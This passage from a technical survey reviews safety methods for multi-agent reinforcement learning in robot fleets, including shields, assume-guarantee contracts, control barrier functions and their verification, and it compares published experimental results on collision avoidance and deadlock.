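The guarantee applies from the first training episode and does not depend on the learning algorithm. It holds only while the shield is running, because agents trained with a shield may still choose moves it would have blocked. It also requires the environment automaton to include everything that can happen. If a wheel can slip but the automaton omits slipping, the shield may allow a move that ends in a crash.

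### One shield for the team or several

A centralised shield checks the joint action of all agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues combined it with CQ-learning on the four grid maps, each with two agents. They compared it with factored shields, each of which monitors one 3×3 block of the map. After 1,000 training episodes, the tests gave these averages:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a centralised shield | Reward with factored shields |
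|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. On three maps, the centralised shield also increased the reward, perhaps because blocking bad moves made learning more stable. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned with factored shields as similar in quality, but on the MIT map those policies earned only about half as much reward. On the same map, independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions in the tests and earned a reward of 77.3, more than either shielded team. This result is encouraging, but only the shield rules out collisions in situations the tests did not include.

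All the shields took less than two minutes to compute on an ordinary computer. However, the computation needed for a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on these maps it failed for more than two, which would rule out the warehouse's four robots. Newer software makes shields easier to build but does not remove this growth. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a Python interface that uses the model checker Storm to compute shields and also applies them. PRISM can compute a safe strategy too, but it has no built-in way to export the full set of permitted choices that a shield needs.

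Factored shields scale better because each handles only the agents currently in its block. An agent can cross a border only if one shield permits it to leave and the next permits it to join. Otherwise, it takes a default action such as standing still. Because the crossing may be blocked, the first shield cannot let another agent into the cell until the departing agent has left. Robots following each other down a one-way aisle could therefore lose time at every border. On all four maps, agents took slightly longer to reach their targets with factored shields than with a centralised one.

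ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained teams of four agents for 20,000 episodes on two navigation tasks, using the deep learning algorithm MADDPG. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. With factored shields, they never collided, though they earned less reward in the second task. The 207 collisions come to just over 0.01 per episode, so an expected-cost limit of 0.01 would have allowed almost all of them. The zero-collision result applies to a version of the tasks in which positions are multiples of 0.1, and extending it to continuous movement requires further arguments.

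### Shields that merge and split

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Every agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close enough to collide, their shields merge into one that checks their actions jointly, and it splits again when they move apart. Because a shield covers only k steps, the program can compute it during operation instead of solving a game for the entire map in advance.

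On grid maps with four agents, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but the agents with dynamic shields earned more and reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested larger teams that had to spread out over landmarks. Here the agents had momentum and needed time to brake. The table compares MADDPG with penalties for collisions, with dynamic shields, and with barrier functions, a technique from control theory:

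| Agents | Penalties: reward | Penalties: collisions | Dynamic shields: reward | Barrier functions: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −84 | 1.3 | −77 | −75 |
| 8 | −119 | 10.0 | −112 | −118 |
| 12 | −141 | 38.2 | −129 | −138 |

Neither dynamic shields nor barrier functions allowed a collision. With 8 and 12 agents, the shields also gave the highest reward, which suggests they interfered less with useful movements.

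The short horizon leaves a gap in the guarantee, because Xiao and colleagues do not prove that each new shield starts from a state in which the team can still win. A shield near the end of its k steps may check only one step ahead. In the braking example, it could let both robots drive on, reducing the space between them from three empty cells to one. They would not yet have collided, but the next shield could no longer prevent it. Xiao and colleagues also did not analyse the computing time. If all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralised one, though it still has to cover only a few steps.

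In these experiments, the shields used the correct equations of motion. In another, they relied on a neural network trained on 300,000 recorded runs to predict where an agent would be after its next action. A wrong prediction can make a dangerous move look safe, so Xiao and colleagues promise safety only "with high probability". They do not calculate that probability, and they leave errors that build up over several predicted steps to future work. In tests with four and eight agents, the safety rate stayed above 90%, higher than with penalties alone. But this rate is per time step, and a fleet with a collision in even 1% of its steps would average five such steps per 500-step shift.

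## Can safety be enforced without a central controller?

A centralised shield checks the robots' actions together, so every robot must send its choice to one place and wait for an answer at each step. Each robot can instead have its own shield, which limits the robot's actions using only what that robot observes. Engineers compute these shields in advance so that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. In the two-robot example, this means choosing one of the safe rectangles from the table of joint actions.

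### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finished centralised shield and split it into one shield per agent. For each situation, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any joint action that the centralised shield permits, and permit each agent its part of it.
2. Take an action that one agent may not yet use, and list every new combination it would create with the other agents' permitted actions.
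3. Permit the action if all these combinations are safe. Otherwise reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining actions of all agents.

Suppose the two robots at the contested cell start with (wait, wait). Letting robot 1 enter creates only (enter, wait), which is safe, so the algorithm permits it. Letting robot 2 enter as well would create (enter, enter), so the algorithm rejects that. Robot 1 gets the right of way only because the algorithm checked it first. The checking sequence is arbitrary and ignores the reward, so priority may go to the robot with the less urgent order.

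If the centralised shield has memory, each agent must be able to track the shield's state. For example, the shield might make the robots take turns at a crossing by recording which one went last. A robot that cannot tell whether the other has crossed will not know whose turn it is. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to determine the shield's next state.

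Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the four two-agent maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Of the 25 joint actions, the centralised shield permitted 23.30 on average and the split shields 22.07. These averages cover all relative positions, and the split shields are more restrictive when the agents are close together. Neither kind of shield allowed a collision, while agents without shields had up to 12.3 per 100 test episodes. Rewards were similar on most maps, but on the Pentagon map the split shields lowered them from about 89 to between 80 and 82.

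Splitting the centralised shield took less than 30 seconds, but that shield has to be built first, which limits the method to small teams. The method also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information, and the warehouse robots do not.

### When agents see different things

Two years later, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) dropped that assumption. The actions an agent may take depend only on its own observation. Since many states can produce the same observation, an action is permitted only if it is safe in all of them, and sometimes no action meets that condition.

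Whether a safe choice exists in one state can depend on choices made for other states. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designers fix the same action for agent 1 in both states, agent 2 would have to act differently in states it can't tell apart. If they fix agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it in the first state and choose the opposite in the second, which keeps the team safe.

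The number of ways to make these choices grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the problem as a list of yes-or-no conditions and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment satisfying all of them. Each state needs one safe rectangle. An action is available after an observation only if the rectangles of all matching states include it, and every observation must leave at least one action available. The shield can also use a fixed number of earlier observations, so if the search fails, a shield with a longer memory may still exist. The general problem is undecidable, so the method will unavoidably miss some shields that exist.

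Their hardest test puts two agents on a grid where they can see only adjacent squares and must move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other up to five squares away for one step and then has to recharge. The table shows average discounted rewards on a 6×6 grid with random starting positions. The last column gives safety violations per 100 episodes, and there were none with any of the shields.

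| Recharge time in steps | Local shields, no memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralised shield | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The longer an agent goes without seeing its teammate, the more actions its shield has to forbid. Remembering earlier observations lets the shield allow many of these actions again, because an agent that saw its teammate a moment ago can rule out many of the places the teammate could be. But memory also increases the size of the solver's problem, from about 15,000 variables without memory to almost 26 million with two earlier observations.

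Local shields can raise or lower the reward. On a 10×10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, agents whose shields remembered one observation scored 57.2, compared with 43.2 without a shield. When the recharge time was four steps, they scored −55.1, compared with 49.8 without one.

### Promises in a fixed order

Larger teams may have no centralised shield to split. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes each agent's shield separately, using only the variables that agent observes. In its main example, a line of cars follows a lead car that no agent controls. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and the gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

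Only the rearmost car can guarantee on its own that it will keep its distance from the car ahead. Any other car might be hit from behind, and in the model a collision brings both cars to an uncontrollable standstill, so the car that was hit can no longer keep its distance.

The solution resembles what human drivers do. The rearmost car promises never to hit the car in front of it, and its shield can enforce this without relying on any other agent. The next car can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, which makes its own promise enforceable, and so on up the line. In general, if φᵢ is the promise of agent i, the rule is

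agent i guarantees φᵢ, assuming φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁

The order matters because circular promises can fail to guarantee safety. Suppose robot 1 promises to keep its distance if robot 2 does, and robot 2 promises the same. If both come too close at once, they collide even though neither has broken its promise. A fixed order avoids this circularity because φ₁ holds without any assumption and φ₂ then follows from φ₁.

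Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a centralised shield for only two controlled cars, but the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full 200-metre range, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten because the cars have equivalent observations and promises.

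The promises also simplify learning. No car has to allow for a crash from behind, so each car's observations depend only on the cars ahead. In cascading learning, the car directly behind the lead car trains first, and its policy is frozen before the next car trains. Each car therefore trains behind the same policies it will drive behind in service, which avoids the problem of teammates that keep changing. If every training run finds a unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no car's cost can fall without another's rising. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each car considers only its own.

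In the ten-car platoon, the cost was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds:

| Method | Shields | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random driving | yes | 71,871 |
| One policy for all cars | yes | only slightly lower |
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 |
| MAPPO, best run | no | 16,854 |

The best MAPPO policy drove very close to the car ahead, risking a crash. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe states. The difference between 26,435 and 16,854 roughly indicates how much caution raises the cost, though the learning algorithms also differed. In a second test, a chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded cascading agents also had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO's best run.

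Warehouse robots meet from all directions, so they have no natural order like that of a platoon or a plant. If the fleet adopted a fixed order, robot 1 couldn't rely on any other robot and might have to give way almost everywhere. Brorholt and colleagues also wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art".

### Promises that depend on each other

Adalat and colleagues search automatically for a contract that gives each agent a local obligation, which is a formula about facts that concern that agent. The obligations can be circular, because each agent may assume that all the others keep theirs. They write requirements in a part of LTL that covers only safety properties, which are properties whose violation always occurs at a definite step in a run.

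A program certifies a contract in five steps:

1. Check that the obligations together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. Translate each obligation into an automaton that enters a bad state, and stays there, once a run has broken the obligation beyond repair.
3. Combine the model of the environment with all the automata into a product automaton. Each of its states (s, q₁, …, qₙ) contains the environment's state s and the status qᵢ of every obligation.
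4. Find the set of states from which the team can keep all obligations forever. Start with the set W₀ of all product states and repeatedly compute

 Wₖ₊₁ = the states in which no obligation is broken and some rectangle of actions has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ

 until nothing changes. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set that this rule leaves unchanged.
5. Accept the contract if the team's starting state lies in this set. In each state, choose one of the suitable rectangles, and give each agent its side of the rectangle as its permitted actions.

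In the two-robot example, suppose the contract requires robot 2 always to wait and requires nothing of robot 1. This contract rules out the collision, so it passes the first check. Any rectangle that lets robot 2 enter can lead to a contract violation, so the program discards it. The largest remaining rectangle lets robot 1 wait or enter while robot 2 waits. This makes the team's best safe action, (enter, wait), available again.

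Requiring the allowed joint actions to form a rectangle, meaning that each agent can choose independently from its own set of actions, never makes a state harder to certify, because a single joint action is already a rectangle with one action per agent. This requirement only limits how much choice the agents have, and the promises influence which choices remain.

Circular reliance is sound here because the program checks all the promises against the same joint actions instead of deriving one promise from another. Suppose every promise has held up to step t, and the team is in the certified set. Every combination of permitted actions then leads to another state in the set, where all promises still hold. Since the team also starts in the set, no promise can be the first to break. Two robots cannot break their promises at the same moment either, because that would require a joint action that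 leads out of the set, and their shields permit none.

The guarantee also requires each agent to be able to work out its permitted actions from the contract and its own observations. If robot 2's view is too narrow to see robot 1 approaching, it can't keep a promise to wait whenever robot 1 approaches, but it could keep one that depends only on its own position, such as never driving east in aisle 3.

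Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, shows how promises help in a longer task. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If either holder may leave at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it out of every doorway. Once both holders promise to stay on their plates, the runner can cross.

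### Choosing among certified contracts

Several contracts can make the same team safe but lead to different rewards. Adalat and colleagues therefore generate many candidates, keep those that pass certification and let the agents try them during training. Each trial lasts five or ten episodes. A selection rule then favours contracts with high recent rewards and, in most of the environments, gives a bonus to those the team has tried less often. It discounts old results because the agents' policies keep improving. The team changes contracts only between episodes, so one certified contract covers each whole episode.

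They compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments:

| Environment | Learning agents | Candidate contracts | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |

Where ordinary separate shields could be built, contracts led to higher rewards, close to those of a centralised learner with a shield. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, excluding the time to build the contract library. But no team had more than three learning agents, and the product automaton grows with each agent's state and obligation, so these results do not show that certification is feasible for the four-robot fleet.

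The warehouse test required that an unloaded robot not stay in front of one carrying a requested shelf, so it is evidence about coordination in queues, not about collision avoidance.

Adalat and colleagues also prove that the best policy available under a library of contracts earns as much reward as the best safe policy overall if some certified contract permits every action that the best safe policy takes. The theorem covers a best policy that chooses one fixed joint action in each state. Such a policy always exists in a finite, fully observed cooperative game.

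The hardest condition to meet is that the library contains the right contract. A large enough set of candidate formulas would ensure this if the formulas can tell the agents' actions apart, but the experiments used only very short formulas. The theorem also concerns the best available policy, which neither the agents' learning nor the selection rule is certain to find.

### Tracking every possible state

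Yang and Yoshida's local shields account for each agent's limited view. Each shield keeps a list of the situations the team could be in, given everything its agent has observed. At each step, the shield updates the list with the moves the team might have made and removes the situations that don't fit the new observation. It permits only actions that are safe in every remaining situation.

An engineer guides the shields with a short program that describes which sets of states the team should move through. This helps even agents that can't observe anything. In one example, two such agents have to get past each other on a small grid. The program lists the safe positions for each agent at each time step, and each agent follows its part without observing the other. PRISM confirmed that they can neither collide nor run out of permitted actions.

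Yang and Yoshida compare two programs for general use. The conservative one looks for permissions that are safe in every situation the team could be in at a given step, and it often keeps the agents where they are. The permissive one chooses separate permissions for each combination of observations.

They also ran the earlier 4×4 test with two agents instead of three. Without a shield, 72.7% of runs ended in a collision and both agents reached their targets in 27.3%. With either shield, there were no collisions, but success varied widely:

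| View in each direction | Conservative: success | Permissive: success | Permissive: no safe action found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 1 cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| none | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |

The choice of program mattered far more than whether the agents saw one cell or two. With two agents, the permissive shield began to fail only when they saw nothing around them. Three agents have less room, and on a 3×3 grid with three obstacles the shield failed in 36.3% of runs even when they could see one cell. This is close to the earlier 41.4% on the larger grid.

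These failures count as collision-free, but the guarantee does not cover what happens after them. A real robot whose shield offers no safe action still has to do something, and even waiting may be dangerous if a teammate is about to enter its cell. An engineer would have to prove that the shields never fail from the fleet's starting positions, as PRISM did for the blind agents, or provide a safe emergency procedure.

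Training does not make up for a shield that is too cautious. In a test with Q-learning on a 3×3 grid, agents with the conservative shield did only slightly better than random ones. With the permissive shield, trained agents had the highest success rates and no collisions, even when they had trained without that shield.

### When messages fail to arrive

A missing message cannot cause a local shield to fail if the shield needs no messages. Contract selection during training is an exception, because all agents must agree on a contract before each episode. Suppose robot 2 promises to wait under contract A, and robot 1 promises to wait under contract B. If robot 1 follows A while robot 2 has switched to B, each assumes the other will wait, and both may enter. The fleet should therefore start an episode only when agreement is certain. After training, it can keep a single contract.

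Late observations can be as harmful as lost messages. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes shields for a single agent that assume the worst possible delay. With a delay of δ steps, the shield has to decide each action δ steps in advance, and the algorithm removes every state from which this can't be done safely. In the earlier braking example, a shield with information one step old must intervene when the observed gap is five empty cells instead of three. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports tests of such shields in a driving simulator, with pedestrians and with cars at intersections.

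Systems that exchange messages in operation need a way to handle missing ones. Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, divide a warehouse fleet into groups, each with its own coordinator. If a message from another group is lost, a recurrent network predicts its content, including the robots' positions. A safety filter then works out every cell those robots could reach in the next step and adjusts the receiving group's moves to avoid conflicts.

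Sun and colleagues report safe operation in the scenarios they simulated. But the filter relies on the robot's predicted position, and if that is two cells off, the robot's true next position may not be among the cells the filter considers. To guarantee safety, a filter would have to start from the last position it received. On an open floor, a robot that moves up to one cell per step could be in any of 61 cells five steps later, and if other robots had to avoid all of them, traffic would soon stop.

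A method can still perform well in tests when its theoretical guarantee may no longer apply. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), the theory requires agents to agree on a certain value. Agents performed similarly when they stopped exchanging it, but the proof of optimality may not hold in that case. The method in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) has no safety guarantee, and its agents continue with their last plan when messages stop. In sample runs, they reached their goals without collisions even when communication was off 75% of the time, but only one agent finished when it was off 95% of the time.

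### When the model or a teammate is wrong

All the shields with guarantees depend on a model of the environment, usually a simplified one. According to Melcer and colleagues, a simplified model is sound if every starting state, transition and observation that can occur in the environment has a counterpart in the model, and every unsafe state corresponds to one marked unsafe. A missing transition, like the slipping wheel, can invalidate the guarantee, but extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. Melcer and colleagues' own model, for example, leaves out the flashlight's charge and instead allows any attempt to switch the flashlight on to fail.

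These conditions are easy to get wrong. Melcer and colleagues' earlier models described only two agents on a grid, yet they wrote several versions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. For environments without a model, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the shield in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provided the agents observe the full state. An engineer would then need separate evidence that the learned shield is correct.

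Contracts improve performance, but they also make robots more vulnerable to each other's faults. Under the cautious rule without promises, both robots wait outside the contested cell, so if robot 2's shield fails and lets it enter, the robots don't collide. Under the contract, robot 1 may already be driving in, and the same fault can cause a collision.

When an agent breaks its promise, the type of contract determines which guarantees can fail. If the agents are ordered so that each relies only on the promises of earlier ones, the guarantees of all agents before the faulty one still hold. In a circular contract, any promise may depend on any other, so one faulty agent can invalidate the guarantee for the whole fleet.

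## What can be guaranteed for robots that move in continuous space?

The shields in the last two sections mostly divide the floor into cells and time into steps. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, and it cannot stop instantly. Control engineers handle this with control barrier functions, which the earlier tests of dynamic shields used for comparison. Like a shield, a controller built on a barrier function changes a robot's command only when necessary, but it limits speeds or accelerations instead of listing permitted moves.

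### Keeping a number above zero

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state x of the robots. All states with h(x) ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of them the robots must have some command u, within their physical limits, that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. h may fall quickly when the robots are far from danger, but the maximum permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. Robots that start with h at or above zero and always obey the condition therefore stay safe.

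Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. If the controller can set their speeds v₁ and v₂ directly, h can simply be the gap minus 1, which falls at the rate v₁ + v₂. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

v₁ + v₂ ≤ gap − 1

At a gap of 3 metres, the robots may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. If each robot's policy asks for 1.5, the total is too high. The controller then looks for the permitted speeds closest to the requested ones, by minimising

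(v₁ − 1.5)² + (v₂ − 1.5)²

The resulting speed is 1 metre per second for each robot. At a gap of 1.5 metres, it is 0.25 metres per second, and the robots never get closer than 1 metre. Finding these speeds means solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do many times per second for a small team. The requested speeds can come from any learned policy, because the guarantee does not depend on them.

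### Limited brakes and a third robot

Motors control acceleration, so speeds cannot jump. Suppose each robot can brake at up to 1 m/s², and the two approach each other at 4 m/s with a gap of 3 metres. They need 4 metres to stop and have only 2, although the gap minus 1 is still positive. A valid barrier function has to include the braking distance:

h = √(4a × (gap − 1)) − w

Here a is the maximum braking deceleration and w is the closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time, 2.83 m/s in this case. At 4 m/s, h is −1.17, so the state lies outside the safe set. At 2 m/s, h is 0.83, and with α = 1 each robot must brake at about 0.29 m/s² if they share the braking equally. When h reaches zero, the robots can still stop in time, but only if both brake fully.

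A third robot can make the conditions impossible to meet. Suppose the middle robot of three on a line is heading for the one in front, while the one behind is catching up with it. Each neighbouring pair has 2 metres to spare and closes at 2.83 m/s, so h is zero for both pairs. The front pair's condition requires the middle robot to brake fully, and the rear pair's requires it to accelerate fully. A collision is already unavoidable, because the outer robots approach each other at 5.66 m/s and need 8 metres to stop, but have only 4 to spare.

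In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested a controller from earlier work that uses this braking formula and makes a robot brake as hard as it can when the controller's conditions conflict. Nearly all robots avoided collisions, but many never reached their goals. The researchers suspect that the remaining collisions occurred because the simulation runs in time steps, while the safety proof assumes continuous control. They also tried simpler handcrafted functions that ignore the motors' limits. With α = 0.1, robots were too cautious to reach their goals reliably, and with α = 1, the required commands exceeded the motors' limits and robots were less safe. Solving one quadratic program for the whole team took too much computation with more than 32 robots.

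### Who should give way, and by how much?

When the conditions conflict, a standard solver reports only that no solution exists. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) shows how to find the cause. The method gives each condition a weight, adds up the weighted conditions, and compares the total demand with what the motors can supply. A solution exists exactly when supply covers demand for every choice of weights.

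Adding the two pairs' constraints with equal weights shows that the three robots cannot satisfy both. Each pair has to reduce its closing speed by 2 m/s every second, so the total required is 4 m/s². The outer robots can supply only 1 m/s² each. The middle robot adds nothing to the total, because any acceleration that helps one pair hurts the other equally, so giving it a stronger motor would not help.

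In symbols, with accelerations measured in the direction the middle robot is driving, the two conditions are

a_front − a_middle ≥ 2 and a_middle − a_rear ≥ 2

Adding them gives a_front − a_rear ≥ 4, but acceleration limits of ±1 m/s² allow a difference of at most 2. In 52 simulated conflicts among larger teams, this analysis identified a small set of pairs, usually just one. Dropping the condition it identified restored a solution in 94% of cases, compared with 4–6% for simple rules such as dropping the closest pair's condition. The pair whose condition is dropped then has no guarantee.

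Conflicts become more common when each robot solves its own quadratic program and takes on a share of every condition that involves it. With equal shares, a robot in a crowd may be unable to meet all of its obligations while its neighbours have braking power to spare. Sah and Keshavan recalculate the shares at every step so that the worst-placed robot has as much margin as possible. They compared the methods in 160 simulated runs with 6 to 12 vehicles of differing motor strength:

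| Division of responsibility | Steps without a solution, 6 vehicles | Steps without a solution, 12 vehicles | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 28.9% | 68.4% | 118 |
| Shares by motor strength | 23.9% | 68.0% | 121 |
| Optimised shares | 6.3% | 7.8% | 24 |
| One program for the whole team | 5.7% | 7.0% | not reported |

Optimised shares remove most of the disadvantage of decentralisation, but violations still occurred in 24 of 160 runs (15%). A central computer also has to know every vehicle's state to calculate the shares. Having a solution at one moment does not guarantee having one a moment later, so robots can still drive into a situation like that of the three robots on a line.

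### Learning a barrier from the neighbourhood

A better barrier function would take a robot's whole neighbourhood into account. Zhang and colleagues learn one with a graph neural network, which can process any number of linked objects. Every robot uses the same network, which links it to every other robot and obstacle point within its sensing radius. For each link, the network converts the relative position and motion into a list of features and multiplies the list by a weight. It then adds up the weighted lists and converts the sum into a single value of h for that robot.

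A robot at the edge of the sensing range must have no effect on h. Otherwise, h would jump when the robot came into range, and the safety proof would fail. In recorded runs, the learned weights approached zero at that distance, although the training did not explicitly require this.

A second network of the same form chooses the robot's command. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in simulation. Label a state unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if no collision follows within a set number of steps, usually 32. Leave other states unlabelled.
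2. Adjust h so that it is positive in the safe states, negative in the unsafe ones, and satisfies the barrier condition in all sampled states.
3. Solve the quadratic program for the whole team, using the current h and a simple controller that steers towards the goals. Train the policy network to imitate the solution.

Without looking ahead, a robot about to crash at full speed could count as safe. Looking only 4 steps ahead lowered the safety rate. After training, the robots run only the policy network and no longer solve the quadratic program.

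### The theorem and the trained network

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single barrier function of this kind can keep a team of any size safe. The theorem assumes that the team starts in its safe set, that the robots' commands always satisfy the condition, and that the function is valid, which by definition means that the condition holds in every possible state of teams of every larger size. Training checks the condition only in sampled states of teams of eight, and the policy network only approximates the commands that would satisfy it. The theorem therefore explains how a barrier trained on 8 robots could remain valid for 1,024, but it doesn't show that this one does.

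The assumptions do not always hold in tests. Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 robots, then tested with up to 1,024 in the same area. In the largest teams, more than 80% of the robots avoided collisions, so up to about 200 may have collided. In a roomier test with 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, over 98% reached their goals safely. The main competitor was InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes collisions. GCBF+ had a success rate 44% higher than InforMARL's with car-like robots and 45% higher with simulated Crazyflie drones.

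All these rates are per robot. The warehouse requirement applies to the whole fleet, so a single collision makes the shift a failure.

The researchers also tested the learned policy on real Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places without a collision in 32 trials, and in another 8 trials they did so around large obstacles. A controller that collides in 5% of trials would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing the first 32 without a collision. Other flights involved eight drones, an obstacle moved by a person, and landings on moving ground robots. A laptop calculated the commands for all the drones and simulated their obstacle sensors, so the trials did not test fully independent robots.

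### Learning the barrier and the task together

GCBF+ needs a model of how the robots move and a simple controller that can already reach the goals. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. Its method, DGPPO, combines a learned barrier with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

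It relies on the fact that, while the robots follow a fixed policy, the smallest safety margin still to come never falls. Let V(x) be that margin from state x onwards. If two robots are going to pass each other with 0.4 metres to spare, V is 0.4 until they have passed, and then it can only rise. V therefore satisfies the barrier condition. Existing reinforcement learning methods can estimate quantities like V from experience, without a model of the robots' motion.

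The barrier condition for time steps allows the margin to shrink by at most 30% per step. Training improves the policy's performance on the task where the policy meets this condition and reduces the violation where it does not.

In seven simulated tasks with three agents, DGPPO kept nearly 100% of agents safe and performed about as well as methods that largely ignored safety. It did similarly well with five and seven agents in the one task tested with more agents. Using the current distance instead of the learned V as the barrier lowered the safety rate by about 15%. The researchers also noticed that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of their baselines, adjusts its penalty with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so the penalty stays almost fixed. When they raised the rate to 0.1, training became unstable.

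The proof applies to the exact V, but the agents use a learned estimate. It also assumes that each agent can determine its own V from what it observes, which isn't possible when a shelf hides an approaching robot. The theory doesn't cover random events such as a slipping wheel. The researchers acknowledge that learning to satisfy the condition in every state is hard.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends GCBF+ to teams of robots with different capabilities. All the robots share one barrier network, which takes those differences into account. This would suit a warehouse with several models of robot, but the network is learned, so someone still has to check that it is a valid barrier function.

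### Checking a learned barrier

A verifier must prove that h is negative in every unsafe state, and that wherever h is not negative, some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. Proving the second part requires bounds on both the network's output and how fast that output changes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to compute these bounds. As with policy networks, the verifier splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive.

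It verified one network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while the general-purpose solver dReal took 635 seconds. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. Another network with two layers of 64 units required over three million regions and 36 minutes, so the difficulty depends on more than size.

These benchmarks are small systems such as a pole on a cart. In the GCBF+ tests, about 90 other robots could fit within one robot's sensing radius without touching. On a flat floor, their positions and velocities alone take about 360 numbers to describe. The verifier would also need to account for what those neighbours can sense, because that determines their commands, which affect how h changes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies related functions that certify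 stability, reports that the computation needed for such splitting grows rapidly with the number of dimensions and that large networked systems are still too large to verify this way.

Some recent methods avoid splitting. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states instead of single samples. If the training error reaches zero, the barrier is valid and needs no separate check. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) handles by far the largest systems. It took about nine minutes on a population model with 1,000 dimensions and about thirteen minutes on a power grid with 13,659.

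The second method depends on monotonicity, which means that if one state starts at least as high as another in every variable, it stays at least as high as both evolve. Robots that give way to each other generally lack this property, since moving one forward can hold another back. The power-grid result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for a warehouse fleet.

Even a verified barrier shows only that a safe command exists. The engineer must also verify that the policy chooses one, or keep solving the quadratic program during operation. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

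### Safe but stuck

The two robots on the line never collide, but they also never reach their goals, because the barrier condition holds both back as they try to move forward. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes such a deadlock as a balance of forces. It proves that deadlocks exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are as close as the rules allow. It also presents an algorithm that gets robots out of a deadlock and on to their goals, demonstrated with two and three robots. The complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) examines which starting positions, goals and controller settings inevitably lead to deadlock in larger teams.

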